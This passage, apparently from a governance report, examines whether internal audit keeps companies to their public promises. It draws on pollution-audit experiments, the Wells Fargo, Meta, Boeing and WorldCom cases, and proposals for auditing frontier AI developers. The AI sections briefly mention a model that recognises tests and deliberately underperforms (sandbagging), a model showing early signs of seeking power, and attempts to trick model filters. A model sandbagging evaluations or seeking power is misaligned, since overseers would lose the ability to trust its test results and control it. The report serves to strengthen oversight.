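The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly over. More honest audits appear to have changed conduct where someone was likely to act on them. Likewise, accurate internal audits may do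 little to stop smaller lapses if the board reacts only to disasters.

### What a company could copy

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. When the accuracy bonuses began in the second year, the auditors' pollution readings rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. But the researchers didn't randomise the timing, and something else could have changed that year.

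Most of the package has some counterpart inside a company. For the board, a sound internal audit function already resembles the new system in that the managers under audit don't choose the auditor or pay for the audit. The public's position is closer to that of the regulator under the old system, because even when auditors have a strong reporting line to the board, they are employed by the company that made the promise.

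The chief audit executive can assign auditors to teams without asking the teams' managers. This matters most for guest auditors, because a manager might otherwise choose sympathetic ones. Random assignment would prevent this, but an AI company may have too few qualified people for that.

The board can fund the audits and make sure auditors' bonuses don't depend on favourable findings or on the release of a product. This is a weaker safeguard than paying auditors from a central fund, because the money still comes from the company. It also doesn't help with auditors who hope to become managers.

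Rechecking is the easiest part to copy and probably the most neglected. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests, without the first team knowing in advance which ones. If repeating a test takes as long as doing it the first time, this would use 32 of the invented developer's 192 audit days. The second team should report separately to the audit committee, because auditors who work for the same chief audit executive can't provide much protection if that person has given in to pressure.

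Bonuses for accuracy require a correct answer to compare with the auditor's. An access log can provide one, since two people can check it against the same rule, but there is none for a judgment about whether managers would retaliate against someone who reports a danger. For such judgments, a bonus for matching a second auditor's opinion might just teach both auditors to give the expected answer.

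The experiment in Gujarat lasted two years, and the one in Java covered a single round of projects. The researchers in both cases warn that collusion could weaken the effects over time. Olken notes that villages might build relationships with auditors that make bribery easier, and suggests that rotating auditors could help. Internal auditors may work with the same colleagues for years. Bribery is unlikely there, but friendship and the wish to avoid a quarrel could have a similar effect.

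### Frankness and the reporting line

The case for having internal auditors report to the board assumes that this makes them franker. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, tested this with 172 experienced internal auditors. They compared auditors' assessments of fraud risk when the report went to the audit committee and when it went to management, at both higher and lower levels of risk.

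The auditors gave lower risk ratings when they reported to the audit committee than when they reported to management. Norman and colleagues attribute this to the personal threat auditors felt, which was greater when they had to report a high risk to the committee.

Auditors may have several reasons for such a fear. An auditor who warns a manager about fraud can often do so privately and let the manager put it right. A warning to the audit committee may embarrass the manager in front of the directors, and the auditor will still have to work with that manager. The directors may also ask why internal audit didn't discover the problem sooner. The surveys of chief audit executives recorded orders to change findings, but an auditor who fears the reaction may soften a rating before anyone gives an order.

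The difference in ratings alone doesn't show which audience received the more accurate one, since auditors could have exaggerated the risk to managers to get their attention. The auditors' reports of feeling personally threatened make it more likely that they softened the lower ratings. But the researchers measured how threatened the auditors felt rather than assigning that feeling at random, so the evidence that threat caused the softening is weaker than the evidence that the reporting line mattered. Auditors in an experiment also don't face the consequences of their ratings.

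The result isn't a good argument for having auditors report only to management. A manager who receives a frank warning about their own department may keep it from the directors, whereas a board that receives a softened warning at least knows to ask questions. But the board can't assume that a direct reporting line will make its auditors candid. It also has to convince them that reporting bad news won't damage their careers.

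Directors could ask for the facts behind each rating. An auditor can easily lower a rating from "high" to "medium", but would find it harder to disguise that staff opened the model weights four times with only one approval. A more elaborate scoring form may be less useful, since Norman and colleagues also had auditors break the fraud risk into parts, and this did not produce the expected benefits.

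Holding auditors personally accountable for their work might also encourage frankness. *Understanding Auditors' Sense of Responsibility for Detecting Fraud Within Organizations* describes an experiment with 878 auditors, 637 of them internal. Those held accountable reported feeling more responsible for detecting fraud than those who remained anonymous. This is consistent with Norman and colleagues' result, because an auditor can feel responsible for finding a problem and still be afraid to report it. A board that wants both diligence and candour might judge auditors by the quality of their tests and avoid penalising them for what the tests reveal.

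In *The Effects of Internal Audit Report Disclosure on Investor Confidence and Decisions*, 70 business students acted as investors. Those who received an internal audit report were more confident that a company's financial information was free of errors and deliberate misstatements. A company may therefore gain trust by publishing such a report, but the experiment didn't test whether the trust was deserved. If auditors soften what they tell the audit committee, they may soften a public report even more.

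### Testing the audit of a promise

The field experiments involved public money and legal limits on pollution, while the experiments with internal auditors concerned fraud and financial information. None tested an internal audit of a voluntary public commitment, and none varied how auditors follow up their recommendations. The results make it plausible that the prospect of an audit would help a company keep its promises, but the size of the effect could be very different from that in the experiments.

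An experiment inside one AI company is a more realistic way to answer the question than a comparison between companies, because too few companies have published safety frameworks. An audit plan always leaves something out, so the company could randomly choose some teams from a group with similar risks and tell only those teams to expect an audit. Someone other than the auditors would then measure how well the chosen teams and the rest kept the company's published commitments.

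Suppose the company has promised to answer every safety report within a week, and staff answer 20% of them late. It wants to know whether the prospect of an audit would halve that rate. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates of late answers without and with the prospect of an audit, the number of reports needed in each group is roughly:

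n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 7.84 follows from the two conventions. With rates of 20% and 10%, each group needs 196 reports, which a large company might collect in a year or two. The company would need more reports if it had to randomise whole departments to stop news of the audits from spreading, as Olken did with subdistricts.

An experiment on the promise that two people approve every access to model weights would be far less practical. At the invented developer, staff broke the rule in 0.1% of accesses. To detect a fall to 0.05%, the company would need about 47,000 accesses in each group, which would take more than 23 years at 4,000 accesses a year. The company could run the experiment on late answers to safety reports instead, but it would then have to guess whether staff who answer reports faster under the threat of an audit would also be more careful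 with the weights.

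## Cases in which internal audit did not stop a broken promise

The rarest breaches are the hardest to study by experiment, and they are often the most damaging. Most of what is known about how auditors miss them comes from investigations after a scandal, when lawyers and regulators can read emails and question the people involved.

### Wells Fargo's promise and its auditors

In its published statement of vision and values, the American bank Wells Fargo promised to satisfy customers' financial needs and help them succeed financially. The promise is vague, but staff broke it under any interpretation. Under pressure to meet sales targets, thousands of employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not authorised, moved customers' money without their consent and falsified customers' personal details.

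Two long accounts describe what Wells Fargo's internal auditors did. The bank's independent directors commissioned the first, the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), for which a law firm conducted 100 interviews. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, later brought charges against two audit executives. After a 38-day hearing, it set out its findings in the *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025).

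Internal audit was, at least formally, well placed to catch the problem. David Julian, the chief auditor, reported to the chair of the board's audit committee. The audit charter made his team responsible for checking that employees followed the bank's policies and the law, and that pay schemes encouraged appropriate behaviour.

Wells Fargo's internal audit function had also received an early warning. In August 2004, a manager in the bank's investigations unit wrote that employees felt they could not meet their sales goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they missed them. The manager recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the goals, and noted that two other banks had dismissed far fewer people after changing their incentives. The chief auditor at the time, a predecessor of Julian's, was among the report's recipients. The directors found no evidence that anyone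 took it further. The bank dropped the goals in 2016.

### How the audits came out clean

The auditors did examine sales practices. In December 2013, they rated the team that investigated improper sales "Effective", reasoning that it identified, investigated and confirmed violations, and that the bank then dismissed the employees responsible. The auditors didn't interview branch staff to find out why so many were cheating.

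The auditors took the rising number of dismissals as a sign that a control was catching wrongdoers, though it could also have meant that something was leading more employees to do wrong. They told the directors' investigators that finding root causes was a job for the business, because it knew its own risks better. But the business had set the sales goals, and its leaders preferred to blame individual employees.

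A 2012 audit of incentive pay had a similar weakness. The auditors concluded that measures of customer service and sales quality adequately balanced the sales targets, but they based this mainly on the plan documents and did not find out how the scheme worked in a branch. In 2013, they rated the culture of the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, as "Strong".

The auditors generally relied on the division's own quality-control team to inspect branches, and audited that team, the kind of arrangement Michael Power calls "the control of control".

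### The audit that lost its subject

After the *Los Angeles Times* reported on the sales pressure in late 2013, ignorance was no longer a good explanation for internal audit's failure to act. Management's risk committee, of which Julian was a non-voting member, rated sales conduct a high risk for nearly all of the next three years, so a risk-based audit plan should have covered it.

According to the OCC, the plans for 2014 to 2016 included only one audit that would have directly tested sales practices in the branches. Julian's reports to the audit committee listed audits of telephone and online sales as the work that covered sales risks in 2014, but much of the misconduct was happening at branch counters.

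Wells Fargo's one relevant audit, of how branches opened accounts, began in 2015. That June, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) criticised the auditors' limited oversight of sales practices, and the bank promised to develop a comprehensive approach. It named Paul McLinko, the executive who led audits of its Community Bank division, as one of the people accountable for doing so. In October, McLinko approved removing sales practices from the audit's scope.

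The board's audit committee didn't hear about the change. It had read in July that the audit would focus on "account-opening and sales practices", and its papers repeated those words in November and the following February. Julian testified that he first learned of the change in March 2016. Later papers described the audit as a review of account opening, without mentioning that it had once covered more.

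Narrowing an audit's scope is harder to detect than cancelling the audit. In this case the audit stayed on the plan, the auditors did the work and the committee received a result. Directors could have caught the omission only by comparing the final scope with the one they had approved. The current Standards require auditors to tell the board about scope limits, but that rule depends on the auditors being candid.

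Julian argued that his team had used "business monitoring", in which auditors follow a division's reports and meetings, and that this was appropriate while controls were changing. The OCC accepted that monitoring can be useful, but McLinko himself testified that it couldn't establish whether controls worked. Controls in a large bank are also nearly always changing. When the scandal became public in September 2016, Julian wrote that he would like to say his team had tested for such activity, but "I don't think we did."

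### What reached the directors

In May 2015, after the Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank, the board's risk committee asked for an explanation. The bank's own investigators had counted 1,229 departures over improper sales in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014. A draft presentation said that about 1% of the division's regional staff had been dismissed for such violations. Someone removed the figure during a conference call, and none of the participants the directors' lawyers interviewed could remember why. Instead, the committee heard that one investigation had led to 230 dismissals. Several directors came away thinking the problem was mostly confined to Southern California.

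Internal audit could have corrected that impression. According to the OCC, Julian told the same meeting that his team had done several audits and found nothing systemic. The OCC concluded that this falsely reassured the directors, because none of the audits had been designed to find the misconduct. In October 2015, the auditors privately judged that the management of sales risks needed improvement, but they didn't tell the board at the time.

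Julian argued in his defence that the directors already knew about the problem from others, and that repeating it would have overwhelmed them with paperwork. He was partly right, since management's reports to the board had listed sales practices as a noteworthy risk from February 2014. But telling directors that a risk is high is different from telling them that internal audit has not tested whether the controls work, and only internal audit could tell them that.

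The OCC also found that McLinko had lost his independence. He wanted the division's leaders to see his team as "more of a partner" than an auditor. The division's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, changed a draft audit report, and her changes stayed in the final version. McLinko also promised her and the head of the division that the papers for the board's committee would contain no surprises. He reported through Julian to the board throughout, which shows that a reporting line can do little about an auditor's wish to get on with the people being audited.

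The Wells Fargo directors also had some responsibility. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, objected that their report largely ignored the board's central role. The directors did admit to accepting assurances that lacked detail, concrete plans and measures of progress. They also thought they should have pressed harder to replace the head of the division. They had serious doubts about her by October 2015, but she stayed until July 2016. Better audits would have given them stronger grounds to act sooner, though they might still not have done so.

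### The case against the auditors, and how it ended

In January 2025, the OCC ordered Julian to pay $7 million and McLinko $1.5 million. Both appealed. In April, the OCC (2025) announced settlements of $100,000 with Julian and $50,000 with McLinko, and personal cease-and-desist orders against both. Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025) reports that neither admitted wrongdoing and that the agency's leadership had changed in the meantime. Orrick's *OCC settles with former bank officer and drops $10M civil penalty* (2025) reports that the OCC also dropped a $10 million penalty against Russ Anderson in October. An OCC spokesperson told Banking Dive that all the agency's actions had been warranted.

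The settlements ended the auditors' appeal before a court could rule on the findings, so the findings remain the regulator's view of a disputed case. Some facts are less open to dispute because they come from the bank's own documents or the executives' testimony. McLinko, for example, acknowledged approving the narrower scope.

Julian maintains that the agency pursued him to distract from its own failures in supervising the bank, according to American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*. Whatever its motives for pursuing him, the agency acknowledged in a 2017 review of its supervision that it had known of about 700 whistleblower complaints in early 2010 and had not followed them up properly.

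The deterrent to other auditors is weaker than the original penalties suggest, because Julian ended up paying about 1.4% of his. But he also spent more than five years fighting the case, which few chief auditors would want to do.

### Is the three lines model to blame?

Wells Fargo had all three lines, and each could assume another was dealing with the problem. The auditors left root causes to the business and the risk staff. The bank's central risk staff depended on the division's own risk officer for information. When the head of investigations warned senior auditors in July 2012 of a "spike" in serious cases, one of them assumed the investigators were following it up.

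The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a British inquiry held after the financial crisis, had described this danger before the scandal broke. Its report, *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), concluded that the three lines of defence had given banks a misplaced sense of security, that responsibilities were blurred, and that front-line staff could leave risk to somebody else.

*The "Four Lines of Defence Model" for Financial Institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) identifies several weaknesses behind the failures at banks. Risk-takers in the first line earn more by taking risks than by controlling them. Second-line staff often lack independence from the business, or the expertise to challenge it. Internal auditors may assess risks poorly and so audit the wrong things. The paper proposes treating external auditors and bank supervisors as a fourth line that exchanges information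 with internal audit.

*Three Lines of Defense versus Five Lines of Assurance* (Leech and Hanlon, 2016) makes a more radical criticism. It argues that the traditional model gives the chief executive and the board too small a role, and that auditors spend too much time on individual processes and controls. It proposes starting with the organisation's most important objectives, making a named manager report on the remaining risk to each one, and having internal audit check those reports. Under this approach, a manager at Wells Fargo would have had to report on whether customers wanted the accounts the bank was opening for them. The bank had data showing that the share of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012.

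The IIA's 2020 revision addressed part of this criticism. It dropped the word "defense", gave the board an explicit role and stressed that the lines should communicate and cooperate. Defenders can also argue that Wells Fargo failed because it did not follow the model. An auditor who lets the first line edit an audit report breaks the model's central rule.

That defence is fair but a little too convenient, since any failure can be blamed on poor implementation. A model that works only if auditors stay candid under pressure needs something to keep them candid. Adding more lines of defence may not help much either. Wells Fargo already had the fourth line that Arndorfer and Minto proposed, a supervisor with access to the bank's records, and the misconduct went on for years.

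### Meta's cross-check programme

Facebook, now Meta, told users that its content rules applied to everyone, but employees found that it was breaking this promise. In *Facebook Says Its Rules Apply to All* (2021), the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Jeff Horwitz used leaked documents to show that a programme called cross-check, or XCheck, shielded some celebrities, politicians and other prominent users from enforcement altogether. For others in the programme, posts that appeared to break the rules stayed up until staff reviewed them, which often didn't happen.

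In a confidential internal review in 2019, reviewers concluded, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly," and called this a breach of trust. This was a strong audit finding because it compared the company's conduct with its public statement and did not redefine the statement to fit that conduct.

Meta's internal review may not have been the work of its internal audit function. It isn't publicly known whether the review reached the board of directors or whether anyone tracked a correction. The programme it examined covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020, the year after the review.

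Meta's spokesman told the *Journal* that criticism of the programme was fair, but that Meta had designed it to prevent mistakes on content that needed more careful judgment. That aim has some merit, because wrongly deleting a journalist's post about a war can do real damage. The spokesman also said that Meta had identified the problems itself and was working on them. The 2019 review had identified them, but two years later the public still didn't know what the reviewers had found.

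Meta had also given an incomplete answer to the Oversight Board, a body it created and funds to review its content decisions. In 2021, it told the board that cross-check affected only a small number of decisions, and later conceded that it should not have put it that way. The board's opinion, *Meta's Cross-Check Program* (2022), concluded that although Meta had claimed the programme was meant to protect human rights, it seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns. It also criticised Meta for not tracking whether cross-check led to more accurate decisions.

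Meta agreed in 2023 to adopt 26 of the Oversight Board's 32 recommendations in full or in part. It declined to publicly label the accounts of the politicians and business partners that benefit. The change came after a leak and an outside inquiry, which suggests that the weak point was follow-up. Nobody with enough authority seems to have made the company change its conduct or correct its public statements.

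### Boeing's repeated corrections

In a 2015 settlement with its regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aircraft maker Boeing paid $12 million and agreed to improve its compliance systems over five years. In 2021, the FAA announced that Boeing had missed some of its targets and collected another $5.4 million under the agreement. By then, two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people, and Boeing had publicly promised to put safety first.

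In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Workers had removed the panel at the factory and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. The FAA then spent six weeks auditing production at Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems and found multiple cases where the companies allegedly failed to meet quality-control requirements. The *New York Times* reported that Boeing had failed 33 of the 89 product audits.

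An expert panel that Congress had ordered after the crashes also published its report in February 2024. The panel had read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewed over 250 people. It found a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees on safety culture, and many staff found Boeing's written procedures for managing safety confusing. Some Boeing employees carry out certification work on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganised their management to protect them from interference, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate against them through decisions about pay and furloughs.

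Little is publicly known about what Boeing's internal auditors found or told its directors, so it is unclear whether they failed. The case does show that a company can accept a finding, promise a correction and still have the same kind of fault years later. In 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, blamed the missing bolts on Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight. It also criticised the FAA for not making sure that Boeing dealt with "repetitive and systemic" problems in how workers recorded the removal of parts.

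The FAA has since verified some improvement. After the accident, it capped 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. In September 2025, it again allowed Boeing to issue some of its own airworthiness certificates, and in October it raised the cap to 42 after its inspectors reviewed the production lines. These decisions are better evidence than a statement from Boeing, because the regulator could have refused. But they concern whether the factory could safely build more aircraft, so they don't establish that employees now feel free to report a fault, which was one of the expert panel's main concerns.

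### When internal audit worked

Wells Fargo's auditors had a modest success with follow-up. In 2012, they found that the team inspecting branches was missing several faults, such as staff failing to destroy bank cards on time. In 2013, they judged the correction inadequate and reopened the finding. In 2014, they found that the faults persisted, downgraded the team to "Needs Improvement" and stopped relying on its work. This is how follow-up should work, but it dealt with bank cards and paperwork, not the false accounts that employees were opening in the branches at the time.

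Internal audit had a much larger success at the telecommunications company WorldCom, though the case involved a legal duty to publish honest accounts, not a voluntary promise. Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003) reconstructed the events in the *Report of Investigation* by a special committee of the company's board. In the spring of 2002, a team under Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, began examining capital spending. They found that accountants had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary running costs as investments, which made the company look profitable.

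Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer and Cooper's boss for most purposes, asked her to postpone the audit. She carried on and went to the chair of the audit committee. By 25 June, about two weeks after Sullivan's request, the board had dismissed him and the company had announced that it would restate its accounts by $3.8 billion.

Cooper's formal position was weaker than Julian's, since she reported mainly to an executive who was involved in the fraud. Her team succeeded because it tested the accounting entries, refused to accept management's explanation and found directors who would act. But it succeeded late. The false accounting had begun in 1999, and internal audit had spent most of its time on operations rather than the accounts. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy the month after the announcement.

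### Why failures dominate the record

The best-documented success is also a famous scandal because companies have little reason to disclose a broken promise that auditors found early and managers corrected. When this process fails, a lawsuit, leak or accident may lead to an investigation that publishes the company's emails.

Suppose internal auditors at 100 companies each discover a serious breach of a public commitment. Ninety companies correct it and ten don't. Outsiders learn of five of the ten failures but only one of the 90 successes. Five of the six public cases are then failures, even though the auditors succeeded nine times out of ten. Case reports therefore can't show how often internal audit works, however many are collected. The statistical studies of misconduct have a related problem, since they also depend on which misconduct becomes known.

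Hindsight also distorts these cases. Investigators at Wells Fargo knew which warnings mattered and could pick them out of thousands of pages. A director reading at the time had a much harder task, because the audit function's quarterly reports alone ran to between 50 and 150 pages and covered sales misconduct alongside embezzlement, loan fraud and false expense claims. Other banks may also have had auditors who were too friendly with the business, but no scandal prompted anyone to investigate.

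Individual cases are better evidence of how a safeguard can fail than of how often it does. One example can prove that an audit can stay on the plan after its most important subject is dropped from its scope, or that a company can leave an accurate internal finding unresolved for years. A board can check for both problems without knowing how common they are, by asking to see each audit's original and final scope and every finding that contradicts the company's public statements.

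## Proposals for internal audit at AI developers

Several papers propose ways to check whether AI developers keep their safety commitments. Some recommend an internal audit function, and others prefer outside auditors. They offer arguments and designs, but none measures whether either kind of auditor makes a developer safer or more likely to keep its commitments. Schuett, one of the first to argue for internal audit at these companies, left that question for researchers to study once a developer had set up such a function.

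### The argument and its limits

Schuett's argument, published in 2023 and revised in 2024, starts from the difficulty of judging the risks of an advanced AI model. Dangerous capabilities can appear without anyone planning them. Little past experience exists for estimating the chance of a disaster, and the methods for assessing these risks are much less developed than those in aviation or nuclear power. He therefore expects some of the methods to be flawed, and thinks companies will probably miss some of the flaws unless somebody deliberately looks for them.

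Internal auditors could start with the tests that developers run for dangerous capabilities. Schuett gives four reasons to doubt the results. The company may never have tested for a certain capability. A model may behave differently in real use than in the laboratory. The people who run the tests often built the model too, and may play down a worrying result because they want to release the model. And a future model might recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests, find out what other developers test for, and challenge optimistic readings of the results. If they had the skills, they could test the model for deception themselves.

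Part of this fits badly with the three lines model, because auditors who help decide how the company interprets a test are doing second-line work. They could avoid this by attending the discussions as observers and reporting on how the researchers reached their conclusion.

Schuett also wants auditors to check whether developers comply with their safety frameworks. The frameworks he discusses committed developers to pausing if the safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. Because a pause would be very expensive, the staff involved have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate. Internal auditors have less to lose from a pause, unless they own shares in the company, as many AI experts do.

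The second benefit Schuett expects is a better-informed board. Most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. A chief risk officer can tell them how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive can tell them how far to trust that estimate. Schuett cites OpenAI as a cautionary example. Its directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information from them. Schuett concedes that it is hard to tell what internal audit would have changed. Internal audit also makes directors better informed only if the auditors are frank with them, and the experiment by Norman and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they would be.

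Finally, internal auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett imagines an engineer who believes that a model is showing early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the auditors, who are independent of the research lead, without taking dangerous technical details outside the company. This would do more to protect the information than to protect the engineer. At Wells Fargo, the warning that reached the chief auditor in 2004 apparently went no further, so employees would still need another channel in case the auditors don't pass a warning on.

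Schuett acknowledges that internal auditors add friction, that senior managers can capture them, and that their value depends on their skill. Few people know both AI and internal auditing, so he suggests that companies train some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing. He also recommends outside assurance as a complement to internal audit, to guard against capture.

He also discusses friction, noting that OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and that auditors might have found flaws that added weeks or months. He argues that such a delay can be in a company's own interest, since Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example shows that a rushed release can be costly, but Bard's mistakes were embarrassing rather than dangerous, and investors reacted at once. A developer that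 skips a test for biological risks may face no consequences for years.

Schuett concludes that the limits of internal audit don't outweigh its benefits, but he doesn't estimate the size of either. His argument is strongest as a point about prudence, because internal audit is ordinary practice at large companies and a developer that claims to handle exceptional risks would need a good reason to do without it. However, AI risk assessment is immature. This makes flaws more likely, which strengthens the case for audit, but it also leaves auditors without settled methods for recognising those flaws, as Schuett acknowledges.

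### What the auditors should examine

Schuett didn't explain how a developer should set up the function. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) address this in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, comparing options for what to audit, who should audit it, how often, and with what access to information.

The proposals distinguish three levels of audit. A model-level audit examines the model itself, for example by testing whether its filters block harmful answers when someone tries hard to get round them. A system-level audit examines the technical and organisational protections around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. A governance-level audit examines who makes decisions, what information they have and whether anyone can override them.

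Assurance about a model goes out of date fastest because people keep looking for ways around its safeguards. Suppose auditors try 500 known ways of tricking a model into explaining how to make a weapon, and its filters stop them all. The next week, somebody publishes a new trick that works. The auditors' conclusion about the 500 is still true, but the board can no longer rely on it to judge whether the model is safe. The company may also have updated the model or changed its filters. Access controls and monitoring systems change more slowly, and decision-making procedures usually change even less often.

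Governance at AI developers isn't very stable, though. Gomez and colleagues themselves note that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025. An audit of who may approve a release could be out of date within months if the company reorganises the teams involved.

Governance audits are also the cheapest and least disruptive, since they consist mostly of interviews and reading documents, but on their own they can mislead. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had documented risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but attackers exploited known weaknesses that staff had not patched. An auditor who read only the policies could have given the company a good report.

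Audits at the other levels also miss things. Testing a model doesn't show whether a thief could copy its weights. Testing the monitoring system can show whether staff would notice a successful attack on the filters, but not how often such attacks succeed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for cases where auditors assess one part of a company correctly but draw the wrong conclusion about the whole company. For instance, they might approve the chatbot that the public uses while researchers inside the company use a more capable model with fewer safeguards.

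Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors choose what to examine by tracing the steps that could lead to a disaster and marking the controls that should interrupt them. For a cyberattack carried out with the company's model, these controls would include the test that should detect the dangerous capability, the decision to release the model, the filters, the monitoring and the response team. The auditors can then spread their work across these controls. If they have time for only two audits, the board would probably learn more from one of the tests and one of the monitoring than from two of committees.

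### A yearly audit and a monthly release

Internal auditors usually examine high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues consider this suitable for governance and the more stable systems, but warn that findings about anything that changes faster may lose relevance months before the next audit. They cite an older estimate from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that major models came out roughly every 110 days, which would mean about three between yearly audits.

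Anthropic appears to have made four releases in 105 days in the summer of 2026, an average of one every 35 days, assuming the following dates are close to the release dates. It published its safety report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, gave results for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. 9to5Mac reported the release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Reuters reported the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. At that pace, Anthropic would make about ten releases between yearly audits. This is one company over one summer, and some of the releases may have been modest updates, but even a modest update can change how a model responds to an attack.

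Gomez and colleagues' sample audit plan allows 100 days for an audit of the tests for dangerous cyber capabilities. If these are working days for one person, four auditors would need five weeks (35 calendar days) and would finish just as the company was releasing its next model.

A yearly audit can still be useful if it examines how a company handles its models in general. Suppose an AI developer has promised to test models for dangerous capabilities before using them internally. Its auditors could take the last ten models and compare the date of each test with the date staff first used the model. The findings would remain relevant after an eleventh model appeared, because they describe the company's usual practice. But they would come too late to stop staff from using an untested model.

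For faster warning, Gomez and colleagues discuss three other schedules:

- **Audits every three or six months.** These suit the fastest-changing risks, or the period after a serious incident, but they take researchers and safety staff away from their own work.
- **Ad hoc audits.** A team can complete a narrow review in six to eight weeks after an unexpected event, such as a release without the required approvals. The board gets a quicker but less thorough answer.
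- **Continuous auditing.** Software checks records automatically as they arrive. A script that looks for accesses to model weights without two approvals could run every night. Somebody then has to check that the script works and that nobody has switched it off.

The audit plan needs its own schedule for updates. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its models. By November, it was reporting a state-sponsored campaign in which AI had done 80–90% of the work. An audit plan written that summer would have been out of date on this threat by the end of the year. Gomez and colleagues recommend a yearly plan with regular updates as the minimum for AI developers. Updating the plan mainly takes the chief audit executive's time, whereas an extra audit occupies the whole team.

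### Who does the work and what they can see

A developer can employ its own auditors, hire a firm to do all the auditing, or combine the two. Its own auditors learn how the company works in practice and can handle secrets without taking them off the premises, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start quickly and brings experience from other clients, but it needs access to sensitive information and may have a conflict of interest if it also sells the company consulting. A developer can change its arrangement over time. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with outsiders, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

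Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who can bring in outside specialists, because this arrangement lets a company combine knowledge of its own systems with skills it lacks. They also expect the specialists to make the audits look more independent. This benefit is easy to overrate, because if the specialists report to the chief audit executive, who reports to the board, the public still doesn't see their findings. The company could advertise the specialists' names while keeping their conclusions private.

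The auditors' access to information limits what they can conclude. Gomez and colleagues adopt four categories from Homewood and colleagues:

| Information | Examples | What auditors can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes | Who is supposed to be responsible |
| Procedural | Written procedures, system documentation | Whether the controls could work as designed |
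| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Whether staff follow the procedures |
| Technical | System logs, test results, model weights | Whether the technical safeguards work |

The risk of a harmful leak rises down the table, from organisation charts to model weights. Auditors with access only to the first two categories can judge how the controls are designed but not whether they work, and should tell the board that they are offering only limited assurance.

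Developers can give auditors partial access. OpenAI let Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, inspect the private reasoning of two of its models for a limited time and at a limited rate. Companies can also use a "clean room", a closed environment in which auditors can study sensitive material but not remove it. Auditors often need less access than the category of material suggests. To check the invented developer's two-person rule, for example, they need the access logs but not the weights.

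### The case for outside auditors

Even if an internal auditor is competent and honest, the public has no good reason to believe the company when it says so. Brundage and colleagues conclude that internal audit functions are too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance on their own. They propose that outside auditors with access to confidential information verify developers' safety and security claims. These auditors would also assess each developer against its own policies, the law and industry best practice, which would go further than a compliance review.

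Besides being independent, outside auditors are more likely to ask about shared assumptions that people who work closely together may have stopped questioning. An auditor who works with several developers can also notice that one of them lacks a safeguard the others have. Employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they haven't reported to management, according to Homewood and colleagues. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes tested models before release and identified safety problems, which the developers then addressed. But these were tests of models, and they don't show that outsiders would be equally good at discovering broken commitments.

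Outside auditors could also help developers across the industry trust each other's commitments, which internal auditors can't do. Suppose two developers would each spend an extra month on safety tests, but only if the other did the same. Each developer's own auditors can confirm to it that it is running the tests, but neither developer has reason to trust the other's auditors. A credible outside report on both would let them both take the extra month. Homewood and colleagues point out that some companies define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released, so one developer's broken promise can weaken the others' standards.

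The main objection is that outsiders may not be independent either. A company that chooses and pays its auditors can replace them with more agreeable ones, and in Gujarat, auditors hired this way reported far less pollution than there was. Brundage and colleagues accept this objection. They want auditors' pay never to depend on the result, and lead auditors to own no shares in the company they audit. They also want the industry to make progress by the end of 2026 towards payment systems that don't tie auditors to the companies they examine.

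Audit firms will find it difficult to avoid depending heavily on any one client in such a small industry. In other fields, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. If a specialist firm's only clients were six AI developers paying equal fees, each would provide about 17%. The firm would need seven such clients to get below 15%, and more than ten to get below 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher threshold may be necessary, or that firms could take on other work, but losing one developer would still hurt a firm financially.

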